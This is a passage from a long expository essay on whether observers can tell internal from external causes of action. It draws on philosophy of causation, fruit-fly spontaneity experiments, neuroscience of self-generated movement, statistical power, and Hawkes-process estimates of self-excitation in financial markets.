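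A structuring cause can be external, as the food supplied by the dog's trainer was. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, points out that a structuring cause is also the triggering cause of an earlier effect, such as the thermostat's connection to the heater. Ludwig also doubts that ordinary explanations of action refer to learning, because we could explain what someone did by citing their reasons even if they had existed for only five minutes. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports another common criticism, that Dretske explained why a type of state causes a type of movement when critics wanted the cause of each particular movement.

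Even so, the distinction helps an observer avoid treating a trigger as the full explanation of an action. If one dog sits at a whistle and another barks, the whistle triggered both actions, but only the dogs and their training can explain why the actions differ.

### The bell and the timer

For the fox, asking what would have happened without each factor gave shares of causation that added up to 200%. In other cases, the same question gives shares that add up to too little. Suppose the box has a timer set to release its arm at noon. One second before noon, a bell rings, the sound releases the arm, and the press switches off the timer. Without the bell, the box would have pressed a second later anyway, so the bell's probability of necessity is zero for a press around noon. The timer was not necessary either, because the bell released the arm without it, so the shares add up to zero.

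Philosophers call this pre-emption, where one cause produces the outcome and stops another that would otherwise have produced it. In overdetermination, both causes run to completion, as when the bell and the timer release the arm at the same instant and either alone would have been enough.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of actual causation, the causes of a particular event, that handles the bell correctly. They start from equations for how each part depends on the others. For the box, these are:

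- The bell releases the arm if it rings.
- The timer releases the arm if it is running and the bell has not already released it.
- The box presses if either one releases the arm.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) sets three conditions for a cause. The candidate cause and the outcome must both have occurred. There must be some set of other facts, possibly empty, such that removing the candidate while holding those facts as they actually were would have prevented the outcome. The candidate must also contain nothing superfluous. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) illustrates this last condition with a fire, where dropping a lit cigarette may be a cause but "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" is not.

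The timer did not in fact release the arm. If we hold that fixed and remove the bell, the box does not press, so the bell is a cause. If we remove the timer instead, the bell still releases the arm whichever actual facts we hold fixed, so the timer is not a cause. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the standard example, in which Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's would have. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) presents an algorithm that finds which fact to hold fixed and also rules out Billy's throw as a cause.

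Describing the outcome more finely can change the result of the simpler test. The bell was unnecessary for a press around noon but necessary for a press one second before noon. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl discuss describing the outcome by its source, which for the box would be "a press that resulted from the bell". They say this "borders on cheating", because one has to know the cause to describe the effect. Recording the time avoids that problem but can make trivial influences count as causes. If a draught slowed the arm by a hundredth of a second, the press would not have happened at exactly that instant without the draught, yet few people would say that the draught made the box press.

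Halpern and Pearl's method also depends on the choice of variables. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) shows that if a model records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, Suzy and Billy play symmetrical roles and both throws count as causes. Similarly, an observer who notes only that the bell rang, the timer was running and the box pressed cannot tell whether the bell or the timer released the arm, because the deciding fact is inside the box.

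Definitions of causation can disagree even when all the facts are known. When the bell and timer release the arm together, each is a cause under Halpern and Pearl's original definition, but only part of a cause under the modified one, where the cause is the pair. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argued that equations are not enough to identify causes and added a theory of what normally happens. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argued that the two main theories in this tradition both violate a constraint that any theory should meet. According to *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), work published in 2025 extended the approach to systems whose equations do not fix a single outcome. Halpern wrote in 2015 that he knew of no convincing way to show that a definition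 is the right one, and that the best he could do was show that it was useful.

### Where the chain of causes begins

All these accounts allow an internal cause to have an earlier external one. The fox crossed because it was hungry, but it was hungry because dry ground had kept worms out of reach. If every internal event has an earlier cause, and the system came into existence at some point, then the causes of any action would eventually trace back to something outside the system, and no action would be self-originated.

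*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) describes the same regress within a person. Muscles move because motor neurons fire, and their firing depends on earlier activity in the motor cortex. There is no clear criterion for deciding which activity started the action.

Defenders of agent causation, such as Roderick Chisholm, hold that the chain of causes starts with the agent, who causes the action directly and not through an inner state or event. Critics find this mysterious because, if an agent has been present all morning, citing the agent does not explain why a hand moved at noon and not at eleven. Ohmura and colleagues add that it is difficult to model how such an agent would draw on experience. They favour Randolph Clarke's version, in which agent causation is the same relation as ordinary causation, except that the cause is a different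 kind of thing. This makes the relation more familiar but still does not explain the timing.

Many philosophers accept the regress and deny that it matters. McAdam (2007) reports in *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* that most contemporary philosophers of action accept Aristotle's view that actions involve movements with an internal cause. On the standard theory, the right mental states must cause the movement in the right way, but those states can have any history. "The right way" is hard to specify. Suppose a waiter intends to drop a tray on a rude guest, and the thought makes his hands shake so badly that he drops it before he means to. His intention caused the movement, but he did not drop the tray intentionally.

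Another complaint is that the standard theory leaves out the agent and includes only states that cause movements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Velleman's argument that people can disown the desires that move them, so the person does not take part just because those desires do. Velleman gives the agent's role to a desire that nobody can disown, the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Alfred Mele replies that no desire can be the agent, because desires do not deliberate or decide, and that the agent is simply the human being who acts. Mele's reply seems right about who acted, but it does not help to identify the right way for a state to cause a movement.

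Ohmura and colleagues try to give the agent a place in a physical model. The model has a lower level of physical quantities, such as neural states and connection strengths, and an upper level of functions that those quantities determine. The upper-level functions alone add nothing, because one can replace them with the physical quantities and still describe the whole system.

The model therefore adds a sequence of symbols that specifies an equation for the functions to satisfy. For example, the sequence might require that applying function X and then function Y gives the same result as applying them in the opposite order. The difference between the two sides is an error, which the lower level works to reduce. Writing x for the lower-level quantities, c for the sequence and w for other conditions, and leaving out inputs, the model has two laws:

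next x = p(x, error(x, c))

next c = P(c, w)

When P changes the sequence, the error changes, and the lower level starts adjusting until the new equation holds. A heating system whose program occasionally changes the target temperature is loosely similar. Ohmura and colleagues treat the law P as the "I" that initiates the action, and argue that this stops the regress because no external trigger alone determines when an action begins.

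The model seems to describe an elaborate form of state-dependence rather than self-origination. Each value of c comes from an earlier value, and the first value and the law P also need an origin. Experience can also influence changes in the sequence, which gives the environment another way to affect the system. Any working system also has to store c physically. If we count c and w as part of the physical state, the two laws combine into one, so the boundary between levels depends on how we describe the system.

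### Which disputes observation could settle

An experiment can show how hunger and food combine, even though nobody can see hunger. The householder could give the fox a meal elsewhere on a random half of evenings and separately randomise whether the bowl is full. This would fill in all four entries of the fox's norm of reaction, provided the meal affects crossing only through hunger.

Whether the bell or the timer caused a particular press is also a factual question, but outside evidence may not be precise enough to answer it. A press one second before noon points to the bell only if the timer is accurate to within a second. Ringing the bell at half past eleven would show that the bell can release the arm, but not that it did so just before noon.

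Observation could also help with the waiter. If he were dropping the tray on purpose, he would probably adjust his aim when the guest moved, whereas shaking hands would not follow the guest. Watching for that adjustment tests whether he was controlling the movement, which seems to be much of what "the right way" requires.

It is less clear how to test Ohmura and colleagues' model. They hold that observable state variables alone cannot describe the system they propose, and that a model without the upper-level law would treat part of its causal structure as noise. Observable variables alone cannot describe a box with a hidden counter either, so unexplained variation would not favour their model. An engineer could alter the sequence in a machine built to their design and watch what followed, but Ohmura and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to do this in a brain.

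No experiment would settle whether training makes sitting the dog's own action, or whether an action is still self-caused if its internal cause came from outside. People who agreed on every result could still disagree about what to call self-caused. Agent causation, by contrast, is a claim about what happens in the world, but a record of movements could count for or against it only if its defenders added a prediction about when agents act.

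## Can an observer show that nothing outside triggered an action?

An action may be untriggered even if every action has an outside cause somewhere in its history. To show that an action was untriggered, an observer has to rule out every outside event that could have set it off at that moment, including those nobody noticed.

### Emitted behaviour

The psychologist B. F. Skinner distinguished respondent behaviour, which is elicited by a stimulus such as a light, from operant behaviour, which the animal emits without any stimulus that the observer can detect. Passingham, Bengtsson and Lau (2010), in *Medial frontal cortex*, illustrate the difference with a dog. If the dog comes to eat food that someone has put down, the first change was in the environment, but if it comes over of its own accord and gets a scratch on the back, the first change was in the dog.

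Skinner's definition is useful for sorting records, because an experimenter can study how rewards affect a rat's lever presses without knowing what starts each press. It is much weaker as a claim about causes, because whether an observer detects a stimulus depends on their senses and instruments. The dog may have heard a chair creak the way it usually does before a walk. The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic because nobody had noticed the tiny movements he was responding to.

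Observers often infer that nothing outside triggered an action. According to Frith (2013), the key feature of a voluntary act for an outside observer is that the preceding context does not fully predict it, which implies that the choice came from inside. But observers can only try to predict the act from the context they recorded. Many researchers instead call any behaviour a "response", which is no safer because it assumes a stimulus even when nobody has found one.

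### Flies in a white drum

In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (2007), Maye, Hsieh and colleagues tried to remove every stimulus that could make a fruit fly turn. They glued each fly by the head and thorax to a copper hook and attached the hook to a meter that measured the fly's turning force. The fly could beat its wings but not rotate. It flew for 30 minutes inside a drum 58 millimetres across, lit evenly from behind. Occasionally it produced a short burst of turning force that would have turned it sharply in free flight. The researchers analysed the intervals between these bursts.

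The experiment used three groups of 13 flies. For the main group, the drum was plain white and still, so nothing the fly did changed what it saw. For the second group, the drum had a single black stripe, and a motor rotated it in response to the fly's turning force, as if the fly were turning. Flies steer by such stripes, so outside stimuli affected this group's behaviour. The third group also controlled the drum's rotation, but the drum had an even pattern with no landmark.

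Tethering matters because a freely flying insect changes its view with every turn, so an observer cannot tell whether the next turn is spontaneous or a reaction to the new view. In the white drum, the flies turned even though the view never changed, so they did not need a visual trigger. The researchers asked whether the irregular timing of these turns was just noise in a brain that otherwise converts inputs into outputs, an idea they call the "robot-hypothesis".

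The researchers began with the simplest kind of noise, a Poisson process, in which an event is equally likely at every moment regardless of what happened before, as in radioactive decay. For each fly in the white drum, they generated an artificial Poisson series of the same length and measured how far the real and artificial series departed from ideal randomness. All three groups of flies departed further than the artificial series did. The p-value, the probability of differences at least that large if the series did not differ, was below 0.0007 for the overall comparison and below 0.03 for each group of flies against the artificial series. The flies had more long intervals between turns than a Poisson process would produce, which ruled out random turning at a constant rate.

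The rate might itself vary at random, for instance because the fly was reacting to a succession of unnoticed events. Statisticians call this a Cox process. An artificial Cox series had a similar excess of long intervals, so the researchers could not distinguish it from a fly by the lengths of the intervals and looked at their order instead. They calculated each sequence's correlation dimension, a measure of its structure, then shuffled the intervals 1,000 times and recalculated it for each shuffled copy. If order did not matter, the original value would be typical of the shuffled copies. The probability of getting the original value by shuffling was below 0.05 on average for the flies and above 0.05 for the Cox series. A fly's next interval therefore depended in some way on earlier ones, which ruled out processes without memory.

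A third test measured how far this memory extended. If each interval is independent of the others, the typical deviation of their running total from its average course grows roughly as the square root of the number of intervals, which is an exponent of ½. All three groups of flies differed significantly from this value (p < 0.001). The researchers also compared the flies with a more elaborate artificial process, a cascade of ten Poisson processes in which each one set the rate of the next. The cascade's exponent differed significantly from ½ only when the links between levels were nonlinear, meaning that effects were not proportional to their causes. Even then, it was significantly smaller than the exponent of the flies in the white drum (p < 0.005).

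In the last test, the researchers used half of each recording to predict the other half, first with one linear rule for the whole series and then with rules that gave more and more weight to similar moments in the past. If the second approach predicts better, the process is probably nonlinear. Forecasts of the intervals between turns improved slightly but consistently, although they were never very accurate. Forecasts of the continuous record of turning force were much more accurate and improved more. Maye and colleagues concluded that no essentially random process, with or without memory, could be the basis of the flies' turning.

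Maye and colleagues also considered whether any nonlinear brain would give this result, using a computer model with three nonlinear generators, one of which activated the other two to produce left and right turns. When they adjusted the model until its output looked like a fly's, the forecasting test detected no nonlinearity. The test detected it only when they made the generators unstable, and then the output no longer looked like a fly's. They inferred that the fly's own circuits must operate in an unstable state, although neither version of the model reproduced both the look of the flies' behaviour and its nonlinearity.

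### Where the irregularity comes from

Maye and colleagues infer from these results that the fly's brain contains an "initiator", a mechanism that starts turns without an outside stimulus. They take noise as evidence that the variability has an extrinsic origin, and unstable nonlinearity as evidence that it has an intrinsic one. By "extrinsic" they seem to mean outside the mechanism that controls behaviour, since the sources of noise they list include chance events within neurons. For an observer who asks whether something in the room set off a turn, the only boundary that matters is instead the fly's skin.

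Neither noise nor order in behaviour shows whether its cause is internal or external. A box that presses a lever at random may contain a radioactive source or be picking up radio static, and one that presses in a complicated but orderly pattern may contain clockwork or be reacting to clockwork next door. The shuffling test has this weakness because the artificial Cox process drew a fresh rate for every interval, so it had no memory. If the rate had drifted slowly with the temperature of the room, long intervals would have tended to come together, and shuffling would have destroyed that order too. It would be harder for an outside influence to produce behaviour that passes the forecasting test, but still possible, since a dripping tap can have nonlinear, unstable timing and the researchers did not control sound.

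The case for an inner source therefore depends heavily on an assumption about the surroundings. Maye and colleagues argue that any remaining variation must have been "infinitely smaller than any of the stimuli known to trigger turning behavior", and they assume that it had no structure in time. The claim about size is reasonable for light, which they controlled closely. But it is less reassuring if, as they conclude, the fly's brain is unstable. Tiny disturbances can have large effects in an unstable system, so a stimulus far too weak to trigger a turn in an ordinary experiment could still determine when the next turn comes.

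Brembs, one of the team, later made much the same point about instability in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (2010), where he describes the fly's brain as a possible amplifier of small random fluctuations. He says it is unknown whether these come from quantum events or from thermal and other noise in the system, and that the source does not matter for his purposes. Anyone asking whether something outside triggered an action would need to know the source, since faint sounds and air currents might also be responsible.

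A strict definition of "untriggered" is also a problem because no action of an unstable system would meet it. In such a system, almost any earlier disturbance, like the draught that slowed the box's arm, may have been necessary for an action to occur exactly when it did. A more useful claim would concern stimuli above a stated strength, or whether outside events change how often the system acts.

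Other evidence makes an inner source more plausible, and most of it comes from looking inside the animal. Brembs reports that silencing some neurons in the ellipsoid body, a central part of the brain, removed the characteristic pattern from the timing of activity in flies walking in small tubes. In other studies, tethered flies turned their heads to follow a moving grating. Their head movements varied more than the signals in their motion-sensitive neurons could explain, so something further along the pathway probably added variation. Flies can also learn to narrow the range of their turns when a beam heats them for turning one way. These findings are good evidence that the variability depends on the brain's state. They are less conclusive about triggers, because if the silenced neurons amplify a disturbance, silencing them would remove the pattern whether the disturbance began inside or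 outside the fly.

An observer could test for a shared outside cause without looking inside the fly. The test would use two flies, flying at the same time in separate white drums in the same room. If sounds or vibrations were triggering their turns, the turns should coincide more often than by chance, unless the two flies reacted in different ways or after different delays.

Later modelling showed that the original disturbance needs little structure. Maesani, Ramdya and colleagues (2015), in *Fluctuation-Driven Neural Dynamics Reproduce Drosophila Locomotor Patterns*, filmed ten flies walking for 30 minutes each in dim red light that flies cannot see, with no odour or air flow. They searched for small artificial neural networks that would produce bouts of walking and stopping of similar length. Half of the 500 networks received random noise. These matched the flies better than networks without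 noise or noise without a network, and as few as two neurons were enough. In the two-neuron networks, activity tended to settle at one of two levels, both too low for walking. Near the higher level, a random fluctuation could lift activity over the threshold and start a bout of walking.

This does not refute the work on tethered flies, because the networks had to match the lengths of the walking and resting periods, not their order, which is what the shuffling test had examined. But it does show that structureless noise can produce structured behaviour after passing through a suitable mechanism. Maesani and colleagues intended the noise to represent fluctuations within the brain, but in the equations it is just an input, and the model would produce the same walking if the noise represented small disturbances from outside.

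The same study also shows why the moments just before an action may not be enough. In a separate experiment, flies from 98 genetic strains received a 30-second pulse of acetic acid vapour, and in most strains they later walked less than they had before the pulse. An observer who arrived after the odour had gone would find nothing in the air to explain how rarely they walked. *Autogenous cerebral processes* defines a brain process as independent of the environment if outside events play no part in how it now develops, even if they shaped the brain's earlier state. By that standard, a walk long after the pulse could still start from within, even though the odour had made it less likely.

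### Movements without a cue

Experimenters who study spontaneous action in people and monkeys usually have to request or train it. A volunteer told to press a button "whenever you like" presses it because someone asked. Passingham and colleagues avoid this problem with a looser definition, under which an outside cue may prompt a self-generated action as long as the cues do not uniquely specify what to do. In one experiment they discuss, monkeys pressed a set of keys either as each key lit up or in an order they had memorised. Passingham and colleagues count only the presses in the memorised order as self-generated. Their definition is closer to state-dependence than to the absence of a trigger, and an observer who had watched the training could have predicted the order.

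The evidence concerns the supplementary motor area and the neighbouring pre-supplementary motor area, on the inner surface of the brain's frontal lobes. Monkeys without these areas made few movements on their own initiative in the dark but responded to a tone fairly normally. Temporarily inactivating the areas severely disrupted sequences that monkeys performed from memory but had no effect on sequences that followed visual cues. These results are good evidence that the two kinds of task rely on different parts of the brain. The experimenters supplied no trigger for the uncued movements, but the results do not rule out other triggers.

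Nachev, Wydell and colleagues (2007), in *The role of the pre-supplementary motor area in the control of action*, had already objected to this kind of comparison. They argued that removing the cue "merely hides the criterion from view", since a person told to choose freely may still be influenced by a previous choice, a noise, an itch or the position of a hand. When nothing favours one option, more possible actions compete, and the extra brain activity may come from resolving that competition.

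Nachev and colleagues tested the idea on a woman who had lost the right pre-supplementary motor area during tumour surgery. An arrow told her which hand to press with, and on a fifth of trials a second signal told her to switch hands. She needed about 278 milliseconds' notice to cancel a left-hand press half of the time, compared with 230 for the right hand. The gap was smaller when she only had to stop, without switching hands, and her ordinary reaction times were normal. The area therefore seems to matter even when outside cues specify every movement, at least when two movements compete. But this was one patient, and in the team's earlier brain scans, free choice and conflict had activated separate, neighbouring parts of the area. The team accepts that these might be different processes. Passingham and colleagues cite another imaging study in which a free-choice task mainly engaged the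 pre-supplementary motor area and a task with conflicting cues engaged a different region.

The disagreement became a direct exchange when Nachev and Husain (2010), in *Action and the fallacy of the 'internal'*, commented on the review by Passingham and colleagues, who replied the same year. Schüür and Haggard (2011), in *What are self-generated actions?*, examined both the review and the reply and found two definitions: operant action, in Skinner's sense, and underdetermined action, which relies partly on a person's experience of having chosen. According to Slors (2019), in *Two Distinctions That Help to Chart the Interplay Between Conscious and Unconscious Volition*, they argue that something must still determine an underdetermined action, and that saying the self starts it spontaneously only brings back the regress of causes.

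A person's own sense of having acted cannot rule out an outside trigger either. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* reports that electrical stimulation of the two supplementary areas can make patients perform movements that they identify as their own. The trigger in those cases was an electrode controlled by the surgical team.

Schüür and Haggard propose that self-generated actions are those that result from combining many different kinds of input. Haggard (2019), in *The Neurocognitive Bases of Human Volition*, gives voting as an example. A vote may depend on a candidate's record, the party's manifesto and even the order of names on the ballot paper, but no single one of these triggers it. A sudden pain in the abdomen makes a person double up, but few people would call that voluntary, although its cause is internal. The proposal seems to better describe what people usually mean by acting on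 their own initiative. It also abandons the idea that such actions are free of outside causes, since a vote may have more of them than a reflex does.

*The neural antecedents to voluntary action* (2014) suggests a different test that does not involve searching for a trigger. It uses the example of the knee jerk. If a person cannot hold their leg still when someone taps the tendon, the movement is involuntary. If they can also make the movement without a tap, there is no reason to doubt that they can do it voluntarily. An observer can check both by experiment, but the results show whether the person can control the movement, not what caused any one kick.

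Much of the laboratory evidence may also come from unrepresentative actions. According to *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Generated Action Sequences* (2026), research in this field has largely studied "free" choices and simple movements made without outside pressure, whereas people normally act on their own initiative to solve a problem.

### How much a negative result can rule out

Testing one suspected trigger is straightforward, but a convincing negative result needs a lot of data. Suppose the box presses its lever in 20% of dark windows, and the observer wants to show that the lamp changes this by no more than 5 percentage points. If there are n windows in each condition and the rate in both is close to p, the 95% margin of error for the difference is:

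margin = 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

For a margin of 0.05 and a rate of 0.2, n is about 490 windows per condition, or 980 in all, which would take more than 16 hours to record if each window lasts a minute. Because the margin shrinks only with the square root of n, reducing it to 0.01 would take about 12,300 windows per condition, or 17 days of continuous recording.

The figure of 490 is also a minimum, because even if the lamp has no effect, the two observed rates will usually differ a little by chance. If they differ by 2 points, the interval runs from −3 to 7, so the observer has not excluded an effect of 6 points. For an 80% chance of an interval entirely within 5 points of zero, the observer would need about 1,350 windows per condition.

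Even if the test succeeded, the lamp could still have triggered some presses. If the true rates were 25% with the lamp on and 20% with it off, at least a fifth of the presses in the light would have depended on the lamp. The number could be much higher if the lamp also prevented other presses, because the two effects would cancel in the overall rates.

The observer can test several candidates at once, such as the lamp, a fan and a recorded noise, by tossing a separate coin for each one in every window. Every window then provides evidence about every candidate. But with ten candidates, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten 95% intervals will miss the true value. Correcting for this raises the minimum to about 1,010 windows per condition, roughly double the number for one candidate.

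Separate tests are particularly likely to miss outside influences on the kind of action that Haggard describes, which depends a little on many things. For example, suppose a box presses in 10% of windows when forty outside factors are all absent, and each factor adds 2 points, so that it presses in 90% when all are present. If the observer randomises all forty and tests each with a 5-point margin of error, only about five tests will detect a difference, and about two would do so by chance even if no factor had any effect. A joint test of all the factors would do better, provided the observer had thought of them.

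The main obstacle is factors that nobody has thought of. Suppose an observer considers three explanations of a press equally likely: the lamp set it off, something unsuspected set it off, or nothing outside did. The observer runs a test that detects the lamp's influence 90% of the time when it exists and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it doesn't. After a negative result, the probability that the lamp was responsible falls from 33% to 5%. The other two explanations rise to 47.5% each, so an inner cause is more likely than before but still no more likely than an unsuspected trigger.

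Shielding can help because it removes influences the observer has not listed. A thick, dark, soundproof enclosure blocks any light or sound, whether or not anyone suspected it. If the box keeps pressing at the same rate, it does not need light or sound to press. The white drum removed visual stimuli in the same way, so it supports the claim that flies can turn without a visual trigger much better than a list of separate tests would.

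A shielded enclosure is an unusual environment and may change the behaviour under study. Maye and colleagues, for example, suppose that their flies were highly motivated to escape. Behaviour in the enclosure is also only indirect evidence about a system's actions elsewhere. A fly can turn in a white drum without seeing anything change, but a fly that turns in a kitchen may be reacting to a moving hand.

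## Can the timing of events separate internal from external causes?

Observers cannot isolate systems such as stock markets and epidemics from outside influences, and may have only a list of the times at which events happened. If each event tends to set off others, the events will cluster, so the list contains some evidence about internal causes. But a changing environment can also produce clusters, and the two explanations are often hard to tell apart.

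### How one event leads to others

The standard model for this problem is the Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971. In this model, some events arrive from outside at a background rate, written μ. Every event, whether or not it came from outside, then raises the rate of further events for a while. The rate at any moment is:

rate = μ + n × (sum of h(time since each earlier event))

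The function h describes how the effect of an event fades, and the area under it is 1. The number n, known as the branching ratio, is therefore the average number of further events that each event directly sets off.

Suppose the background rate is 2 events per hour and n is 0.6. The 2 outside events directly set off an average of 1.2 more, which set off 0.72 more, then 0.43, and so on. The total comes to 5 events per hour, of which 3 are internal. The internal share is 3/5, the same as n. Filimonov, Wheatley and Sornette (2018), in *Effective measure of endogeneity for the Autoregressive Conditional Duration point processes*, show that this holds generally if n is below 1 and the background rate is constant:

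- Internal events per hour = μ(n + n² + n³ + …) = μn / (1 − n)
- All events per hour = μ / (1 − n)
- Internal share = n

As n approaches 1, the chains of events become very long. An outside event starts a chain that averages 2.5 events, including itself, when n is 0.6, and 100 events when n is 0.99. Researchers call a system "critical" when n equals 1, because each event then directly triggers one more on average.

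The model also gives the probability that each event came from outside. With a background rate of 2 events per hour, that probability is 80% during a quiet spell, when the total rate is 2.5 per hour, and only 10% during a burst at 20 per hour. Averaged over all events, the probability of an internal origin is the branching ratio n, and *A Mixed Self-Exciting Process to Model Epileptic Seizures* (2026) interprets the ratio this way.

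Researchers usually estimate n by finding the values of μ, n and h that make the observed times most probable. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) describes a simpler approach: comparing the variance of the number of events in a time window with its mean. The two are equal for a Poisson process, in which events are purely random. Self-excitation raises the ratio of variance to mean, which is 1/(1 − n)² in windows much longer than the memory of the process, or 6.25 when n is 0.6.

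### What counts as internal

In a Hawkes process, calling an event "internal" means that an earlier event in the record triggered it, not that a decision or a hidden state caused it.

The box from earlier sections illustrates how far this is from the usual meaning. Suppose it presses its lever more often when its battery is full, but no press affects any other. The model would classify every press as background, and so as external, although the cause is inside the box. Now suppose that each press shakes the table, which sometimes makes the lamp flicker, and the flicker sets off another press. The model would classify the second press as internal, although its immediate trigger was outside the box. A high branching ratio is therefore evidence that a system's past actions lead to later ones, whether inside the system or through its surroundings, but it is little evidence about whether the system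 is autonomous.

### A changing background looks like self-excitation

The internal share equals n only if the background rate is constant. Suppose the box's presses never set off others, but it presses 2 times an hour on quiet days and 8 times an hour on busy days, and each day is equally likely to be quiet or busy. The daily count has a mean of 120 and a variance of about 5,300, which is 44 times the mean. An observer who assumed a constant background would solve 1/(1 − n)² = 44, get an n of about 0.85, and conclude that 85% of the presses were internal, when none were.

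The same problem arose with the flies in the white drum, and fitting a Hawkes process doesn't solve it. If the model doesn't allow the background rate to change, it can only account for clusters through self-excitation.

### Are markets nearly self-driven?

The best-known dispute over the branching ratio is about financial markets. According to the efficient-market hypothesis, prices respond almost immediately to new information and otherwise do not change. Critics think many price changes are reactions to earlier price changes.

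In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) tried to measure how many price changes had internal causes. They studied futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, using 24 million changes in the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices from 1998 to 2010. To limit the effect of a changing background, they fitted a separate Hawkes process to each window of 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The branching ratio was about 0.3 from 1998 to early 2000 and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. They concluded that more than 70% of recent price changes were internal, and linked the rise to the growth of computerised trading.

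They also compared two sudden falls in 2010. On 27 April, prices fell after a ratings agency downgraded Greek and Portuguese debt, and n stayed at its usual level. On 6 May, a large sell order set off a "flash crash" among trading programs, and n rose from an average of 72% to 95%. The comparison is encouraging because the observer has separate information about what happened outside the market, but it covers only two days.

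"Internal" here also means only that earlier price changes triggered later ones. A trader who wants to buy a large amount will often split the order into small pieces, and Filimonov and Sornette list this practice among the mechanisms behind self-excitation. The model may then attribute the later price changes to the earlier ones, even though a single decision caused them all and may itself have been a response to news.

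In *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013) analysed the same kind of data and found that n had been close to 1 throughout 1998 to 2011. They used two-month periods instead of half-hour windows, and a function h that fades much more slowly. To explain the earlier result, they simulated markets in which n was always 1 but reactions became faster over the years. When they analysed these simulations in half-hour windows, as Filimonov and Sornette had done, n appeared to be below 1 and rising. On this view, short windows had missed the slow reactions, and the market's reactions to itself had become faster since 1998 while n stayed close to 1.

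Filimonov and Sornette replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) that long windows have a worse problem, because the number of price changes varies greatly from day to day. They replaced each day's price changes with independent random events at that day's average rate, so that no event set off any other. When they joined the days into two-month windows, as Hardiman and colleagues had, the fitted n was close to 1 for almost the whole period studied. It stayed above 0.8 when they left out unusually short trading days.

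The standard check on such a fit rescales time according to the fitted rate, after which the events should look completely random. These events did, so the check did not reveal the error. A much smaller change in the background can also distort the estimate. Filimonov and Sornette joined two simulated series with a true n of 0.5 and backgrounds that differed by 40%, and the estimated n was 0.9.

They found other sources of error in the data and the fitting:

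- The exchange sent price changes in bundles about a second apart. If an analyst treats such times as accurate to a millisecond, independent events can give an n of 0.86.
- With a slowly fading h, a few unusually long gaps can push the estimate up. In one simulation, lengthening 1% of the gaps raised it from 0.7 to 0.98.
- A search for the best fit can stop too early. For March and April 2001, one solution had an n of 1.11, close to what Hardiman and colleagues had reported, but another with an n of 0.08 fitted the data better.

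Hardiman and colleagues had adjusted for the usual pattern of a trading day, which is busiest near the open and the close. But adjusting for an average pattern doesn't account for news on a particular day. On 18 September 2007, for example, trading jumped when the American central bank announced an unexpectedly low interest rate. An analysis that removes only the average pattern will count much of that jump as internal.

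This is a strong objection to the claim that markets are critical, but it does not establish the lower figure. The half-hour estimates also assume a constant background within each window, and they miss slower reactions, which Filimonov and Sornette acknowledge probably makes them too low. Their 2012 paper cited good results on the standard check as evidence for the model, but they later wrote that a badly wrong model can pass that check.

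Other evidence does suggest that markets generate much of their own movement. *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes* (2021) cites a finding that most large price jumps in individual stocks during the trading day happen independently of news releases. But a jump without published news may have had an outside trigger, such as a fund selling shares because its clients wanted their money back.

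If n really is close to 1, there is also a limit on how precisely a record can show it. *Learning the exogenous rate but not the distance to criticality* (Herrera-Marín, 2026) shows that the information about the relative size of 1 − n is roughly N(1 − n)², where N is the number of events. For a million events and an n of 0.999, this equals 1, which is too little to tell reliably whether outside events make up 0.1% of the total or 0.2%, although the average chain would be twice as long in the first case. The rate of outside events is easier to learn, at least in the long-memory processes studied in the paper. Much of the information about it comes from quiet spells, when few recent events could have set off the next one.

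### Estimating both sources together

One remedy is to let the background rate vary and estimate it along with n. *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) does this for Japanese stock-index futures, on the grounds that surprising economic news temporarily makes a market more active. Such a method has to distinguish a changing background rate from self-excitation, mainly by using the delays between events. Events triggered by earlier events tend to follow them after a typical interval, whereas the timing of outside events doesn't depend on earlier events.

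Koyama and Shinomoto (2020), in *The statistical physics of discovering exogenous and endogenous factors*, worked out when this clue is good enough. Their method assumes that the outside rate changes smoothly, then finds the amount of variation and the branching ratio that best explain the record. Either can come out as zero, so there are four possible verdicts:

| Verdict | Self-excitation detected | Changing outside rate detected |
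|---|---|---|
| Poisson | No | No |
| Exo | No | Yes |
| Endo | Yes | No |
| Exo+Endo | Yes | Yes |

A verdict can be wrong even when the model is right. Koyama and Shinomoto show that the method will treat the outside rate as constant if its fluctuations are too weak. Write μ for the average outside rate, σ for the typical size of its fluctuations and τ for how long they typically last. The fluctuations go undetected if:

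σ²τ / μ < 1 / (2(1 − n))

The threshold is 0.5 when n is 0 and 1.25 when n is 0.6. Suppose the outside rate averages 2 events per hour, typically differs from that average by 0.5, and takes about 5 hours to change. Its scaled strength is 0.5² × 5 / 2, or 0.625, which is above the first threshold but below the second. The method would therefore detect the fluctuations in a system without self-excitation (n = 0), but if n were 0.6, it would return "Endo" and treat the outside rate as constant.

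The length of the record does not appear in the formula. A longer record contains more fluctuations but no more events in each one, so it doesn't make the rate easier to track. Koyama and Shinomoto note that a histogram method has the same threshold when n is 0, and infer that the limit doesn't depend on the method. That seems too strong if the observer only wants to know whether the rate varies at all. With enough data, the variance of the counts could show that, provided the observer already knew there was no self-excitation.

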